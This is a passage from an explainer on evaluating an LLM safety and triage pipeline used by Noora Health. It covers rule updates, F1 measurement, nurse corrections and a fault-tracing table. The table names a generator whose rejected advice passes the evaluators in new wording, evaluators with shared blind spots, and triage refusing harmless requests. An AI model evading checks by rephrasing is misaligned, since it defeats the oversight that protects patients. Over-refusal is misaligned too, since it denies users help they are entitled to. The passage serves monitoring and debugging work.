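On 100 conversations about ethics, it found eight gaps, generated 24 tests and made five updates. F1 rose from 86% to 93%. The paper mentions a held-out set for accepting changes, but its published algorithm calculates both scores on the same conversations that prompted the updates, so the gain on new conversations could be smaller. When Broadhurst and colleagues built the first set of rules, F1 was 93% on the training conversations and 91% on new ones.

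The paper describes the new conversations as unlabelled, but F1 requires labels, so a service that copies the method still needs people to label them. It also needs another way to find dangers that the general check misses. The rule for restoring an old version is too lenient for serious harms, because F1 can rise when an update removes many false alarms but starts to miss a few overdoses. A builder should also keep a fixed set of serious cases and reject any update that misses one the old version caught.

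Staff corrections are another source of evidence. Noora Health's nurses can mark missed emergencies and false alarms as they work. Since launch, the new triage system has processed 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them, with a reported false-alarm rate of 17.8%. In the test, about 38% of flags were wrong. If both figures measure the share of flags that were wrong, nurses may be leaving many false alarms uncorrected. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses make mistakes under time pressure. Corrections are therefore more useful for detecting sudden changes than for measuring the error rate, and experts should still label a random sample.

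Clinicians have added 48 rules to Noora Health's triage since launch without changing the model's instructions, so the team doesn't have to repeat the full evaluation each time. A new rule can still cause false alarms, but a builder who stores the extracted symptoms can test the revised rules on old cases without calling the model again.

### Tracing a fault to its stage

When triage makes a mistake, Noora Health's staff can check whether the system mistranslated the message, extracted the wrong symptoms, got the patient's situation wrong or lacked a rule. Clinicians add missing rules and symptoms, and they work with engineers on extraction errors. Developers of other pipelines can trace mistakes in the same way if they log each stage's input and output.

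| Symptom in the logs | Stage likely at fault | Test that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts fail the evaluators after triage gave the messages a very low risk score | Triage | Have experts label those messages, then run triage alone on similar ones |
| Triage flags far more or fewer messages in one language | Translation or triage | Have speakers of the language check the translations and label a sample |
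| Triage blocks many requests that reviewers consider harmless | Triage threshold | Generate answers to a sample in a test environment and run the evaluators on them |
| The route is correct, but users reply that they do not understand | Templates | Send a test message through every route in every supported language |
| Answers leave out facts that the approved documents contain | Document search or generator | Give the generator the right passage by hand and see whether the answer improves |
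| Rejections rise suddenly after an update | Generator or evaluator | Run the new evaluator on stored drafts, then the old evaluator on new drafts |
| One evaluator stops rejecting anything | Evaluator or its connection | Send it a draft that it should reject, then disconnect it and see what the user receives |
| The evaluators pass nearly every draft, but users report harm | Evaluators with shared blind spots | Have experts label a random sample of passed drafts and count the joint misses |
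| Later drafts pass with the same advice in different words | Feedback to the generator | Have experts compare the rejected and released drafts |
| The number of verdicts does not match the number of drafts | Connections between stages | Follow single messages through the log and count the entries at each stage |
| Waits become longer while the generator's speed stays the same | Slowest evaluator, or retries | Compare start and finish times, then repeat the test without that evaluator |
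| Harmless refusals rise only when every stage is running | Interaction between stages | Remove one stage at a time, then remove pairs |
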